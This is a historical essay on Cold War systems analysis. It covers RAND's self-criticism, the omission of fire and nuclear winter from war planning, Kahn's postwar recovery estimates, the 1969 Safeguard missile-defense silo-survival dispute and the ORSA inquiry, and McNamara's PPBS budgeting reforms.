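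Deciding how many weapons to buy is a different problem from deciding where to aim them. Kent had made this distinction in 1960, when he helped persuade the services to accept a single nuclear war plan. He argued that the planners' job was to make the best use of the weapons they had, and that whether those weapons were enough was a separate question. McNamara could likewise use the destruction of cities to decide when to stop buying missiles and still want a president to have choices other than attacking cities in a war.

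McNamara needed a limit on the number of missiles, and counterforce did not provide one. Every new Soviet silo was another target, so the Air Force could always justify another missile, whereas the number of large Soviet cities was nearly fixed. But a force several times larger than the standard required, aimed largely at Soviet missiles, could still look like preparation for a first strike, whatever reason he gave for buying it.

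## What did the calculations leave out?

For decades American war planners left fire out of their estimates of the damage from nuclear weapons. RAND and the Pentagon counted mainly blast and fallout, and nobody calculated what smoke from the fires would do to the climate until the early 1980s. In the 1950s some RAND staff had warned that an analyst could reason correctly from poor assumptions and mislead everyone who relied on the result.

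### Warnings from inside RAND

The RAND economists Alchian and Kessel (1954) gave the broadest warning in *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*. They thought that systems analyses, as the Air Force was then using them, might do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft. They objected that people treated the result as a decision. Acquisition Talk's *B-52 Development and Defense Lessons from Armen Alchian* (2018) quotes Alchian's view that a systems analysis only generates the implications of the information put into it. If that information is doubtful, the alternative with the best score may be a poor choice.

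Alchian and Kessel wanted the Air Force to develop several different weapons and choose among them once it knew more. Suppose, with invented figures, that three bomber designs have a 60, 50 and 40 percent chance of working, and that each costs $100 million to develop. Even if analysts correctly pick the first, the Air Force has a 40 percent chance of ending up without a working bomber. If it develops all three and their failures are independent, that chance falls to 12 percent (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6). The extra $200 million is cheap if the alternative is a multibillion-dollar order for an aircraft that doesn't work. But it reduces the risk much less if all three designs depend on the same untried engine.

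In Acquisition Talk's *The choice between unique and diverse actions in weapons acquisition* (2022), the two economists call themselves "obstinately insistent" on this point for research and development, but keep an open mind about procurement. This distinction is sensible because variety becomes expensive once aircraft are in service. Acquisition Talk's *Aircraft sustainment costs, inventories, and implications for design choices* (2019) quotes a modern estimate that 360 fighters of one type would cost about $3.0 billion a year to operate and maintain, while 72 each of five types would cost about $6.8 billion. Some of that difference may arise because the Air Force buys more of the aircraft that are cheap to run.

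Later in the 1950s, the RAND economist Burton Klein and his colleagues studied how particular weapons had been developed. According to Hounshell's *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (1997), their cases supported Alchian and Kessel. But Klein's group was already skeptical when it began, so the cases are weaker evidence than a neutral sample would be.

By then RAND had become less ambitious. Paxson's bomber study had ignored, among other things, how little bomb material the country had, and a large air defense study also failed. Hounshell writes that RAND then gave up on a general theory of air warfare and turned to narrower problems, including where to base bombers. The basing study mostly concerned aircraft the Air Force already had or had ordered, so it was less open to Alchian and Kessel's objection than a forecast of the best bomber for 1965 would have been.

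The physicist Herman Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann criticized certain common practices among analysts in "Ten Common Pitfalls." Its companion paper, *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (Kahn and Mann, 1957), explains that the criticism began as a "diatribe." They softened it and removed the classified and personal examples, with some regret. They also wrote that Albert Wohlstetter, who had led the basing study, and Andrew Marshall, another RAND analyst, were in a creative sense co-authors of "Ten Common Pitfalls."

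One pitfall of systems analysis was "modelism," in which an analyst becomes more interested in the model than in the world it is supposed to represent. *Pitfalls of analysis*, a short RAND paper from 1959, also stressed that the question matters more than the model.

Another problem was unstated assumptions. In a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria, Kahn and Mann describe staff papers that open with a list of assumptions. Many of these turn out to be irrelevant, while others that influenced the result are left out. They wrote that a mathematician usually states assumptions more clearly but may be no better at choosing them.

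They also warned that estimates of average performance are usually goals. In their example, a porter tells a traveler that his average tip is $2. The traveler pays it, and the porter remarks that nobody has ever come up to his average before. Small exaggerations compound when a mission has several steps. If each of five steps works 90 percent of the time, 59 percent of missions succeed, but if each step really works 75 percent of the time, the success rate falls to 24 percent.

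RAND did not hide these weaknesses from its clients. *Analysis for Military Decisions* (Quade, 1964) collected the lectures from a RAND course meant to teach officers how people could misuse analysis. But no one could tell from general warnings which physical effect was missing. A sensitivity test changes only the numbers already in a model, so an analyst who varied the blast radius would not discover that the model left out fire damage.

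### Fire

Lynn Eden found in *Whole World on Fire* that American war plans counted only the blast damage from nuclear weapons and left out fire. In a city, the intense heat of a nuclear explosion and the wreckage from its blast start thousands of fires at nearly the same time. These can merge into a single mass fire, as they did at Hiroshima, and the rising hot air then pulls in strong winds that feed the flames from every side. Eden concluded that the government had underestimated what its weapons would do and had built far more of them than its own plans required.

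Fire could damage a much larger area than blast. Atomic Archive's review of *Whole World on Fire* (2005) describes Eden's example of a 300-kiloton weapon exploding over the Pentagon, which would set about 45 to 60 square miles on fire. By the usual scaling rules, such a weapon, exploded at the best height, would put 5 pounds per square inch of blast pressure on about 26 square miles, roughly half the area of the fire. That pressure is enough to wreck most houses. For buildings that can withstand twice as much, the area of severe blast damage shrinks to about 13 square miles, around a quarter of the area of the fire.

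Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on war plans while at RAND, made a stronger claim, quoted in the blog post *Fire excluded from U.S. nuclear death estimates*, that firestorms would reach two to five times as far as the blast damage. They would therefore cover 4 to 25 times the area, because area grows with the square of the radius. The Pentagon example supports only the bottom of this range, and only for fairly strong buildings.

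Fire would also kill a larger share of the people inside the area. Many people survive in houses that blast has wrecked, but few could survive in the middle of a mass fire. In Hamburg in 1943, people sheltering in basements died from heat and carbon monoxide.

Ellsberg called the omission of fire deliberate, but Eden's explanation is more convincing. During the Second World War the Air Force had concentrated on destroying particular buildings with high explosive, and after the war it employed people who knew how structures fail under pressure. They improved their blast predictions year after year. Fire depends on the weather and on what there is to burn, so planners considered it too unpredictable to include and put little effort into learning to predict it. Eden adds that experts outside the military also put more effort into predicting blast than fire. Planners came close to including fire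 in the early 1990s.

Physics Today's review of *Whole World on Fire* was hostile. The reviewer, who had studied weapons effects since 1980, thought Eden had mistaken something specialists already knew for a conspiracy. Specialists may well have known it, but that doesn't explain why the war plans left it out. The reviewer also misread Eden, who attributes the omission to ordinary professional habits.

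Planners also had a respectable reason to leave fire out. An officer who must be sure of destroying a factory counts only the damage he can rely on, and if blast alone is enough, any fire damage is extra. Like RAND's a fortiori method, this settles doubtful points against the expected conclusion. But it is cautious only when the aim is to destroy something. Using the same figures to estimate how many people a war would kill leaves out what may be the largest cause of death.

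### Smoke and climate

Because planners ignored the fires, they had no reason to think about the smoke. In 1975 the National Academy of Sciences examined the worldwide effects of a large nuclear war and considered damage to the ozone layer and dust in the upper atmosphere, but not smoke from burning cities.

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated in *The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War* that burning forests, cities and oil fields would produce enough smoke to darken much of the Northern Hemisphere for weeks. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published *Nuclear Winter*, which gave the subject its name. In their main case, a war using 5,000 megatons lowered temperatures in the interiors of continents to between −15 and −25 °C. They calculated that as little as 100 megatons might have a similar effect if it all fell on cities.

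Their model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, without seasons or the warmth of the oceans. When Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model in 1986, they found much less cooling and compared it to autumn rather than winter. Many people concluded that the danger had gone away, although even a few degrees of cooling in summer can ruin a harvest. In later models, the cooling lasted longer. Soot absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises. Once above the rain clouds, it can stay up for years. In 2017, smoke from forest fires in British Columbia rose this way from about 12 to 23 kilometers in two months.

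The current dispute is mainly about how much soot would get that high. The amount depends on the area that burns, how much fuel it holds, how much of the fuel turns to soot, and how much of the soot escapes the rain. If each of the last three figures could be anywhere from half to double its best estimate, the total could be anywhere from an eighth of its best estimate to eight times that estimate.

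In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed low, with little effect on the climate. Alan Robock and other nuclear winter researchers replied that the simulated city had too little to burn. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tons of soot into the upper atmosphere could starve more than five billion people within two years, assuming that countries stopped trading food.

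Work since then has refined the later steps more than the early ones. In 2025 researchers at Pennsylvania State University calculated that global corn production would fall by about 7 percent after a small regional war and by about 80 percent after the largest war they considered. The same year, the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a review of the whole chain from explosions to food supplies. It found large gaps in knowledge of the fires and their smoke. A United Nations panel of 21 scientists is due to report in 2027.

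The evidence supports a serious risk of famine after a large attack on cities, but not a confident estimate of the number of deaths. The effects of a small war are even less certain.

### Kahn's postwar table

Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) contains the best-known American estimate of what a country would be like after a nuclear war. Kahn drew on research on the effects of bombs that he had access to at RAND, and on a 1957 study of civil defense that he directed. Many readers found the book repellent. In one table, Kahn matched the number of Americans killed to the time the economy would need to recover.

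| Deaths | Years to recover |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

Kahn called these outcomes tragic but distinguishable. He wanted officials to see that a war killing 10 million people would be very different from one killing 80 million, and that preparations could affect which one happened. His point is fair and does not depend on the exact figures.

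The figures look more exact than the reasoning behind them justifies. The recovery time is close to one year for every two million deaths throughout the table. For the economy, Kahn imagined the fifty or so largest urban areas as one country and the rest of the United States as another, and argued that the second could rebuild the first in about ten years.

Herman Kahn tried to be thorough. He divided the study of a nuclear war into eight parts, which covered fallout, emergency repairs, long-term rebuilding, medical problems and genetic damage. He also proposed grading food by its radioactivity. Older people would eat the more contaminated grades, because they would probably die of something else before they developed cancer. But he assumed that farmers would still be able to grow the food. Such a long and careful list of dangers can mislead readers more than a short one, because they have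 less reason to suspect that something is missing.

If a war killed 20 million Americans directly and two failed harvests then starved another 60 million, the recovery time in Kahn's table would rise from ten years to fifty, even though the attack was the same. The United States might avoid much of that famine, since in 1960 it had large grain surpluses and fed animals a great deal of corn that people could eat instead. Countries that depended on imported food would fare worse, and Kahn's table did not count their dead.

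### Which conclusions would change

The finding that SAC's bombers were vulnerable would stand, because it depended on blast alone, and burning fuel could only make the losses worse.

The ranking of the basing systems would probably stay the same too. If fire made each American bomb more destructive, every system would need fewer missions to destroy the same industrial targets and so would cost less. The overseas system would still lose far more aircraft on the ground, because those losses depended on Soviet bombs.

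In its work on damage limitation, Kent's team had estimated that fallout shelters would save lives for roughly $100 each. The team counted everyone who survived the attack, including some who would have died later in fires or of hunger. But even if nine out of ten of the people the shelters protected had died later, the shelters would have cost about $1,000 for each life saved, no more than the team expected to pay to extend blast shelters to smaller cities. A more serious problem was that analysts who had not thought of a failed harvest had no reason to compare shelters with stores of food. Leaving out fire and hunger also made survival look more likely than it was, which makes McNamara's decision against trying to protect most of the population easier to defend.

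Eden is right that planners who counted fire could have met an assured-destruction standard with fewer weapons. If fire made each one-megaton warhead as destructive as two, killing a quarter of the Soviet population would take about 145 of them instead of about 290. It is less clear that planners would have built fewer. McNamara's planned force hardly changed when he lowered the standard, and many of the additional weapons were for missile silos, which are not flammable.

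Wohlstetter's argument for forces that can survive an attack also stands, but the danger he saw in vulnerable forces would be smaller if leaders believed in nuclear winter. In Schelling's model, a government should wait as long as the chance, P, that the other side attacks anyway is below 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack and peace is worth 1. Suppose that any attack also ruins the climate, at a cost of c to both sides. Waiting is then better as long as:

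P < 1 − h/(1 + c)

If h is 0.9 and c is 1, the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.55, because even a perfect surprise attack would now hurt the attacker. This damage deters leaders only if they know about it and believe it would happen, and in the 1950s nobody did. It is also a weaker deterrent to an attack on remote airfields and silos, which would produce much less smoke than an attack on cities.

Kahn's claim that the country could recover from a nuclear war is the most vulnerable to omissions. He could defend it against the dangers he had listed, but it could hold only if no other danger was large, and he had no calculation to show that.

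## Why did experts using similar calculations disagree about missile defense in 1969?

The experts disagreed about a few inputs, and many of them were also arguing about different questions. Albert Wohlstetter estimated that about 5 percent of American Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in the mid-1970s. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had evaluated weapons for the Pentagon, estimated about 25 percent. Their estimates differed because they made different assumptions about the strength of the silos, the size and number of Soviet warheads, and whether the Soviet Union could replace missiles that failed during the attack. But opponents of missile defense mainly argued that the proposed system would not protect the silos and that submarines and bombers would survive to retaliate anyway, and an estimate of surviving silos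 could not settle either point.

### From defending cities to defending silos

*Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (Doty, 1972) describes a January 1967 White House meeting where President Johnson's past and present science advisers and heads of defense research considered a nationwide defense against Soviet missiles. None of them thought it would work. That September McNamara nevertheless announced Sentinel, a lighter system meant to stop a possible Chinese attack. Congress approved the money with little debate, but many citizens objected when the Army began acquiring land for missile sites near Boston, Chicago and other cities.

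In March 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used essentially the same weapons but would mainly defend Minuteman silos. *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, which opposed the system, called the new purpose a response to a political problem. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Johnson administration had already asked for some money to defend silos, which is compatible with the newsletter's account.

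The threat to the silos was the SS-9, a large Soviet missile that might carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The Soviet Union had a little over 200 SS-9s. *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (Press, 1969) reports the official forecast by John Foster, the Pentagon's research director. Foster said that if the Soviet Union built 500 SS-9s with three warheads each by 1975, possibly fewer than 100 of more than 1,000 American missiles would survive.

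### Where the two estimates parted

Rathjens and Wohlstetter compared notes on April 22, 1969, the day before they testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee, so Wohlstetter could list their differences in a supplement to his testimony. Zarate and Sokolski reprint the supplement.

| Input | Rathjens | Wohlstetter |
|---|---|---|
| SS-9 missiles | 500 | 500 |
| Accuracy and reliability | Same as Wohlstetter | Same as Rathjens |
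| Silo hardness (resistance to blast) | Two-thirds above the official figure | Official figure |
| Warheads on each missile | Four of 1 megaton | Three of 5 megatons |
| Failed missiles | Not replaced | Many replaced |
| Silos surviving | About 25 percent | About 5 percent |

Rathjens had worked out the hardness from an unclassified Pentagon chart, which Wohlstetter said Rathjens had misread. Using the official hardness and the larger warheads, Wohlstetter calculated that the share of American missiles surviving would fall from 25 to 16 percent. If the Soviet Union also replaced missiles that failed before or during launch, 8 or 9 percent would survive. Replacing some that failed later in flight would lower the figure to about 5 percent.

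The accuracy and reliability figures were secret, but an outsider can roughly reconstruct the calculation. Rathjens gave each arriving warhead about a 60 percent chance of destroying a silo. Correcting the silo hardness raises this to about 72 percent under the kill-probability formula that Wohlstetter and Hoffman used in 1954. Also assuming five-megaton warheads raises it to about 98 percent, close to Wohlstetter's figure of nearly 99.

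Suppose that there are 1,000 silos and that 80 percent of the missiles work. Rathjens's 2,000 warheads are enough for two per silo, from different missiles. If a warhead from a working missile has a 60 percent chance of destroying its silo, the silo survives one warhead with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.6), or 0.52, and survives both with probability 0.52², or 27 percent. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

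| Change to Rathjens's assumptions | Silos surviving |
|---|---|
| None | 27 percent |
| Official silo hardness | 18 percent |
| Three 5-megaton warheads per missile | 16 percent |
| Six 1-megaton warheads per missile | 14 percent |
| 90 percent of missiles work | 21 percent |
| Every failed missile replaced | 26 percent |
| 420 missiles instead of 500 | 35 percent |
| CEP a quarter smaller | 13 percent |
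| CEP a quarter larger | 42 percent |

The two men agreed on accuracy, which affects the result at least as much as anything they disputed. Replacing failed missiles makes little difference under Rathjens's assumptions, because a one-megaton warhead often reaches a silo without destroying it. It makes a large difference with the official estimate of silo hardness and three 5-megaton warheads. Those warheads destroy nearly every silo they reach, so most of the surviving silos are ones whose attacking missile failed. Replacing every failed missile then cuts the share of silos that survive from 13 percent to 2 percent.

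This helps explain a dispute that lasted years. Rathjens wrote in June 1969 that he and Wohlstetter differed mainly over replacing failures. Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey replied that this was untrue in a letter printed in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972). Wohlstetter had also done the calculation for one-megaton warheads without replacement, using the official hardness and the secret estimate of how many an SS-9 could carry, and found that 7.3 percent would survive. The reconstruction above gives about 7 percent with six warheads per missile. Rathjens was right that replacement accounted for most of the drop from 16 percent to 5, but a force with more small warheads could reduce survival to a similar level without it.

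Rathjens said that a quarter of the missiles would survive even if the SS-9 force grew as fast as the Pentagon's "most worrisome projections." Wohlstetter showed that this claim was too strong, because Rathjens had used the projected number of SS-9s but assumed they carried fewer or smaller warheads than in the official estimates.

Another opponent, the physicist Ralph Lapp, made a worse mistake. He calculated that 76 percent of the silos would survive what he called the maximum Soviet threat. He assumed that the Soviets would hold a quarter of their 333 SS-9s in reserve and use the rest to fire two warheads at each silo they attacked, leaving most silos alone. Firing two warheads at each silo makes sense if there are enough for every silo. In Lapp's calculation there were not, and the Soviets could have destroyed nearly twice as many silos by aiming each warhead at a different one. In a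 second calculation he dropped these tactics but assumed that the SS-9 was much less accurate, and again found that at least half the American missiles would survive.

### How far anyone could trust the numbers

It was uncertain whether the Soviet Union could replace failed missiles in the middle of an attack. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised the government on strategic weapons for more than a decade, thought it possible in principle. But a computer might have to calculate hundreds of new flight paths within seconds, and the SS-9 might need hours to adjust to a new target. The Pentagon had considered and rejected such a system for Minuteman. Doty adds that Soviet planners could not have relied on it without extensive tests in which they fired many missiles together.

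Wohlstetter complained in return, fairly, that the critics assumed "rather backward Russians and very advanced Chinese." When they discussed attacks on Minuteman, they doubted that Soviet engineers could do by 1976 what American engineers already knew how to do. Yet their arguments about Sentinel assumed that China's first missiles would carry defense-penetrating devices that had taken the United States a dozen years to develop.

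Philip Morse, who had directed the Navy's operations research in the Second World War, thought the whole argument over 5 or 25 percent survival was unscientific. His wartime analysts had found that weapons in the hands of troops usually did about a third as well as their designers promised. They corrected their estimates with data from battle, which nuclear analysts lacked. In the reconstruction, cutting each Soviet warhead's effectiveness to a third raises survival, before any replacement, to 71 percent with Rathjens's assumptions and 64 percent with Wohlstetter's larger warheads and official hardness. An error of that size would change the result by far more than the difference between the two men's estimates.

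Wohlstetter's old warning against counting on an incompetent enemy still applied, but neither percentage was a forecast. The calculation was more useful for showing that accurate missiles with several warheads could eventually make the silos vulnerable, which most of the opponents accepted. The Federation of American Scientists noted in December 1971 that nobody had yet confirmed a Soviet test of independently aimed warheads, so it was still unclear when the silos might become vulnerable.

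### The 1971 inquiry

In November 1969, three months after the Senate vote on Safeguard, Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America to examine the professional conduct of his opponents. He was a member of the society, but they were not. Rathjens and two MIT colleagues, the physicist Steven Weinberg and the former presidential science adviser Jerome Wiesner, refused to take part. The society appointed a committee of six and published its findings in September 1971, along with guidelines for analysts.

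The committee praised Wohlstetter's calculations and criticized Rathjens for misreading the chart and making assumptions it considered biased. It also faulted Wiesner, Weinberg, Lapp and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Hoeber and McGarvey thought some of the worst lapses were outside the dispute over percentages. Wiesner had said, without justification, that he was using the Pentagon's official kill probability. In another paper, he, Rathjens and Weinberg had counted the cost of all 12 Safeguard sites as the cost of defending Minuteman, although the system had other purposes.

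Five of the society's 13 officers and council members opposed publication, saying that the society should not act as a court. Morse, the society's first president, protested publicly. Donald Rumsfeld, then a counselor to President Nixon, wrote to the society's president that it had "performed a magnificent service." According to Doty, all but one of the Safeguard supporters he knew of who were familiar with the technical questions liked the report, and every opponent criticized it.

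Howard Margolis, an analyst who had written a long account of the 1969 debate, agreed that Rathjens had overstated his case but called much of the committee's 12-page treatment of the matter nit-picking. The committee had not mentioned that Rathjens publicly retreated from the strongest version of his claim two months before the Senate voted. Hugh Miser, who edited the society's journal, replied that nobody had shown any of the findings to be wrong. His reply was a reasonable defense of the committee's arithmetic, but it didn't answer the complaint that the committee had checked the wrong part of the debate.

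### What would survive besides Minuteman

The difference between 5 and 25 percent was about 200 missiles. The United States also had 656 missiles on 41 submarines, and its bombers. Douglas Brooks, a member of the society, wrote that a sound deterrent should not depend on the exact performance of any weapon, and that the submarines already gave the country one. He therefore thought the small differences in the silo calculations were insignificant.

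Wohlstetter answered that submarines, bombers and land-based missiles could each fail for different reasons, so it was risky to let one of them become vulnerable and rely on the others. He also thought it wasteful to maintain 1,000 missiles in order to have a few left after an attack. A force useful mainly for striking first would make a crisis more dangerous, as he had argued about bombers in the 1950s. These are good reasons to do something about vulnerable silos, but they would also support replacing some of the missiles with submarines.

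The bombers' survival depended on timing. If the Soviet Union launched its submarine missiles and its ICBMs together, the submarine missiles would hit the bomber bases first, and Minuteman crews would have time to fire before the ICBMs arrived. If it timed them to arrive together, the earlier launch of the ICBMs would give bomber crews warning to take off. Safeguard's supporters described a way around this called pin-down, in which submarines would also explode warheads over the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles from launching. Panofsky thought this would take an enormous increase in Soviet missiles and greater reliability than the United States could hope to achieve. Hoeber and McGarvey thought it would be no harder to coordinate than Japan's attacks on 29 targets in December 1941.

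The committee ruled that anyone who doubted pin-down had to consider every reasonable tactic and show that none would work. Similarly, it required supporters of Safeguard as a whole to show that the system was desirable under one reasonable set of future conditions, but required opponents to show that it was undesirable under all of them. R. Stanley La Vallee, who otherwise welcomed the inquiry, compared this to licensing a drug because it helps one kind of patient. Garwin made the same objection using car insurance, which is worth having in some futures but not at any price. They were right, because almost any weapon would pass if its supporters had to find only one future in which it helps.

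### Whether Safeguard would work

Opponents spent most of their effort on the question of how strong Soviet forces could be before Safeguard stopped helping, and how weak before it became unnecessary, which the silo calculations left out. Garwin argued that Safeguard could help only within a narrow range of Soviet strength, because enough silos would survive a small attack without it and a large attack would overwhelm it.

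The reconstruction illustrates this. Suppose the United States wants 250 silos to survive an attack by SS-9s with three 5-megaton warheads each and no replacements. Without a defense, that many would survive until the Soviet Union had about 320 missiles. If Safeguard could shoot down 100 warheads, an invented figure, the limit would rise to about 353. At 50 new SS-9s a year, the rate the administration projected, the Soviet Union could build the 33 extra missiles in about eight months. It might not need them, because the defense of Minuteman relied on two radars that other missiles could destroy.

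Hoeber and McGarvey objected that the United States could enlarge Safeguard as the threat grew. Garwin had compared the system to a 200-foot rope sold for a 300-foot descent, and they answered that the height of this cliff was not fixed. The dispute therefore depended on how the cost of adding to the defense compared with the cost of adding to the attack, which Kent's team had studied for cities in 1964. The committee criticized the opponents for neglecting this comparison, but the administration was asking for the money and had at least as much duty to supply the figures. Panofsky and others had argued that a cheaper system designed specifically for silos would do better. According to Garwin, the Pentagon had come to agree by 1971.

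The committee conceded much of this in the last two pages of its analysis. It wrote that supporters of defending Minuteman would have to show at least that all the American forces left after an attack would be inadequate without the defense and adequate with it. Neither side had done so, and the administration seemed to have avoided the question of how easily an enemy could counter Safeguard. Leslie Edie, the society's vice president, explained that a study of the whole deterrent would have been far beyond the committee's means. His explanation is believable, but the narrower study was a poor basis for publicly judging which experts had served the Senate well.

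The explicit calculations were still useful because they let even La Vallee, who had not followed the debate closely, see from Wohlstetter's comparison exactly where Wohlstetter and Rathjens differed. Silo hardness could be looked up, but the number of warheads on a future SS-9 was a forecast, and assumptions about replacing failed missiles rested on a guess about what Soviet commanders would trust. If the two men had given only their conclusions, a senator would have had to choose between them by reputation. According to *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, a later retrospective, the debate was the first in which experts fully explored the technological arguments for such a decision in public.

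The senators still had to decide whether an uncertain defense of one part of the deterrent was worth billions of dollars. Some also considered its value as a bargaining chip in arms talks with the Soviet Union, which was not part of any of the silo calculations. In August 1969 Safeguard survived the critical vote, 51 to 50. Its site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

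## Why did systems analysis lose its standing?

Officers and members of Congress turned against systems analysis in the 1960s because it gave a small civilian staff a large say in decisions they were used to making themselves. President Johnson extended the method to civilian agencies in 1965, and most could not carry it out. By 1970 many people also blamed it for the Vietnam War, although systems analysts had little influence on how the United States fought and often doubted the official claims of progress.

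### Hitch's budget and Enthoven's office

In *Oral History Transcript*, Enthoven (1968) recalled being frustrated at RAND by 1959 because good studies of important problems seemed to end up in the files. His superior, Charles Hitch, suggested that he spend a year in the Pentagon, and Enthoven started in its research office in May 1960. After Kennedy's election, McNamara made Hitch his comptroller, and Hitch telephoned Enthoven almost at once. Enthoven ran systems analysis under Hitch from 1961 and became an assistant secretary, with his own office, in 1965.

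Before the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS), the Pentagon divided its budget by what it bought, such as personnel, procurement and research. The Joint Chiefs recommended forces without estimating their cost, and the budget staff recommended totals without saying what forces the money would buy. Under PPBS, Hitch's staff assigned every cost to a military mission, such as strategic retaliation or tactical air power, and projected forces and costs several years ahead. The Air Force's Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Polaris submarines appeared in one program, so McNamara could compare how much each would add to retaliation for another billion dollars. Hitch had expected to introduce the system gradually, but McNamara told him to cover the whole department within a year.

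Enthoven's office told McNamara what the Joint Chiefs' proposed forces would cost, what forces the comptroller's budget would buy, and what options lay in between. In 1961 Enthoven advised him not to demand to see every study done in the department, because people would then press the analysts to bias their results. McNamara demanded the studies anyway and told Enthoven to keep them honest.

Enthoven described analysis as the servant of judgment. He thought the problems he worked on had no best answer, but that an analyst could help to avoid bad ones. When his office and the Army disagreed about missile defense, McNamara told him and the Secretary of the Army either to agree on the calculations or to write down where they differed and how much it mattered. Most of the dozens of disputes they started with turned out to make little difference. The one that mattered a lot, how the Soviet Union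 would react to the defense, had received very little attention.

### Officers and experience

In 1963 General Thomas White, a retired Air Force Chief of Staff, wrote in *The Saturday Evening Post* that he was deeply worried by the "tree-full-of-owls" intellectuals who had come to Washington. He doubted that overconfident young professors and mathematicians were worldly enough to stand up to the Soviet Union. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, told a House subcommittee in 1966 that the analysts had little technical training and knew little about naval operations. He said the American colonists would never have revolted against the king if they had used the analysts' methods.

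Fred Kaplan recounts that Enthoven answered the charge of inexperience in nuclear war by telling an Air Force general that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had. That answer would not have worked against Rickover, because the Navy had run ships on nuclear power for years and he knew more about them than anyone in Enthoven's office.

Rickover wanted the aircraft carrier CVA-67 to have nuclear power, but in 1963 McNamara chose oil. *Uses and Limitations of Systems Analysis* (Whitehead, 1967), an MIT thesis, traces how each side used analysis in the dispute. A nuclear carrier can steam at high speed for years without refueling, so ship for ship it is clearly better, but it costs more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a nuclear carrier and its escorts cost 20 percent more than conventional ones. A budget that buys six conventional groups then buys five nuclear ones, and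 McNamara had to ask whether five of the better kind would do more than six of the other. Rickover's experience was good evidence about what one ship could do, but much weaker evidence about how many the country should buy. When engineers produced a simpler plant with two reactors instead of four, McNamara approved nuclear power for the next carrier, the *Nimitz*.

The services had also left choices for civilians to make. Perry (1969), in *The Air Force and Operations Research*, argued that all three tried to avoid unpleasant choices among their own programs, such as missiles over bombers, and preferred to let somebody else take the blame. Civilian officials stepped in when a service would not choose, or chose so badly that they stopped trusting it. The services set up their own systems analysis groups, but often used them to produce evidence against outside studies. Perry worked for RAND,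 which benefited from the services' weakness in analysis, so his account isn't neutral. But one of Enthoven's figures supports it. In 1968 the Joint Chiefs agreed on a recommended force that gave every service what it wanted, which didn't help the secretary decide what to leave out. It would have cost $110 billion, when the administration had asked Congress for close to $80 billion the year before.

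### Congress and the TFX

The TFX, a fighter later named the F-111, did more than any other case to turn Congress against McNamara. In 1961 he ordered the Air Force and the Navy to develop a single aircraft for both services. The Air Force needed a long, heavy aircraft that could fly at supersonic speed close to the ground. The Navy needed a short, light one that could circle for hours near a carrier and then land on the deck.

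In November 1962 McNamara gave General Dynamics the contract for the TFX, a fighter-bomber for the Air Force and the Navy, although the officers who had evaluated the designs preferred Boeing's. General Dynamics' two versions shared about 84 percent of their parts, compared with about 61 percent for Boeing's, and McNamara expected the greater similarity to save money. Senator John McClellan opened an investigation the next year, and the government's chief auditor told the senators he could find no documented cost study behind McNamara's judgment. The Navy's version grew far too heavy, and Congress stopped funding it in 1968, though the Air Force flew its version into the 1990s.

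Critics cited the TFX as proof that systems analysis did not work. In *How Much Is Enough?* Enthoven and Smith treated it as a case of too little analysis. According to *Too Little McNamara?*, Time's review of the book, they explained that McNamara let both services add more performance requirements than one aircraft could meet. They were right in the sense that a systems analysis would have compared one shared aircraft with two separate ones across a range of possible weights and costs, and McNamara could show the senators no such comparison. But their defense is a little too convenient, because McNamara had overruled his officers on the strength of his reputation for calculation, and Congress naturally trusted the next calculation less.

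Members of Congress also disliked judging between rival sets of numbers. Acquisition Talk's *If Congress doesn’t make multi-billion dollar weapon decisions, who should?* (2021) reproduces a complaint that Senator Karl Mundt made at hearings on PPBS in 1967. He said that the executive branch should choose among defense systems, because senators were neither economists nor engineers. Enthoven and Smith asked who should make multibillion-dollar decisions if Congress should not, and found it ironic that PPBS offered members more information than some of them wanted. Their reply is fair on the constitutional point, but Mundt had no staff who could check Enthoven's figures.

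Congress could still reject the objective. Whitehead's other case was a plan for Fast Deployment Logistics ships, which would carry Army equipment and wait near possible trouble spots. McNamara's analysts had good reasons to think that using these ships with large transport aircraft was an economical way to get troops overseas quickly. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, objected that if the United States could easily go anywhere, it would always be going somewhere. Congress refused to pay for the ships. Better cost estimates would not have answered Russell's objection, because the analysts had compared ways of intervening quickly and he doubted that the country should make intervention easier.

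### PPBS in the civilian agencies

In August 1965 Johnson told his cabinet to adopt PPBS across the government, and it took effect with the budget for fiscal 1968. Each agency had to state its objectives, compare ways of reaching them, and project costs and results for several years.

Enthoven had already tried this kind of work outside defense. Coal producers and railroads wanted tighter limits on imports of the heavy oil that Northeastern power stations burned, which they said would save jobs in Appalachia. He and Hitch calculated that each job saved would cost electricity users at least $12,000 a year, and probably many times that. The government dropped the proposal. Another of his studies found that a supersonic airliner could cover its costs only on fairly optimistic assumptions, but the government went on funding one until 1971.

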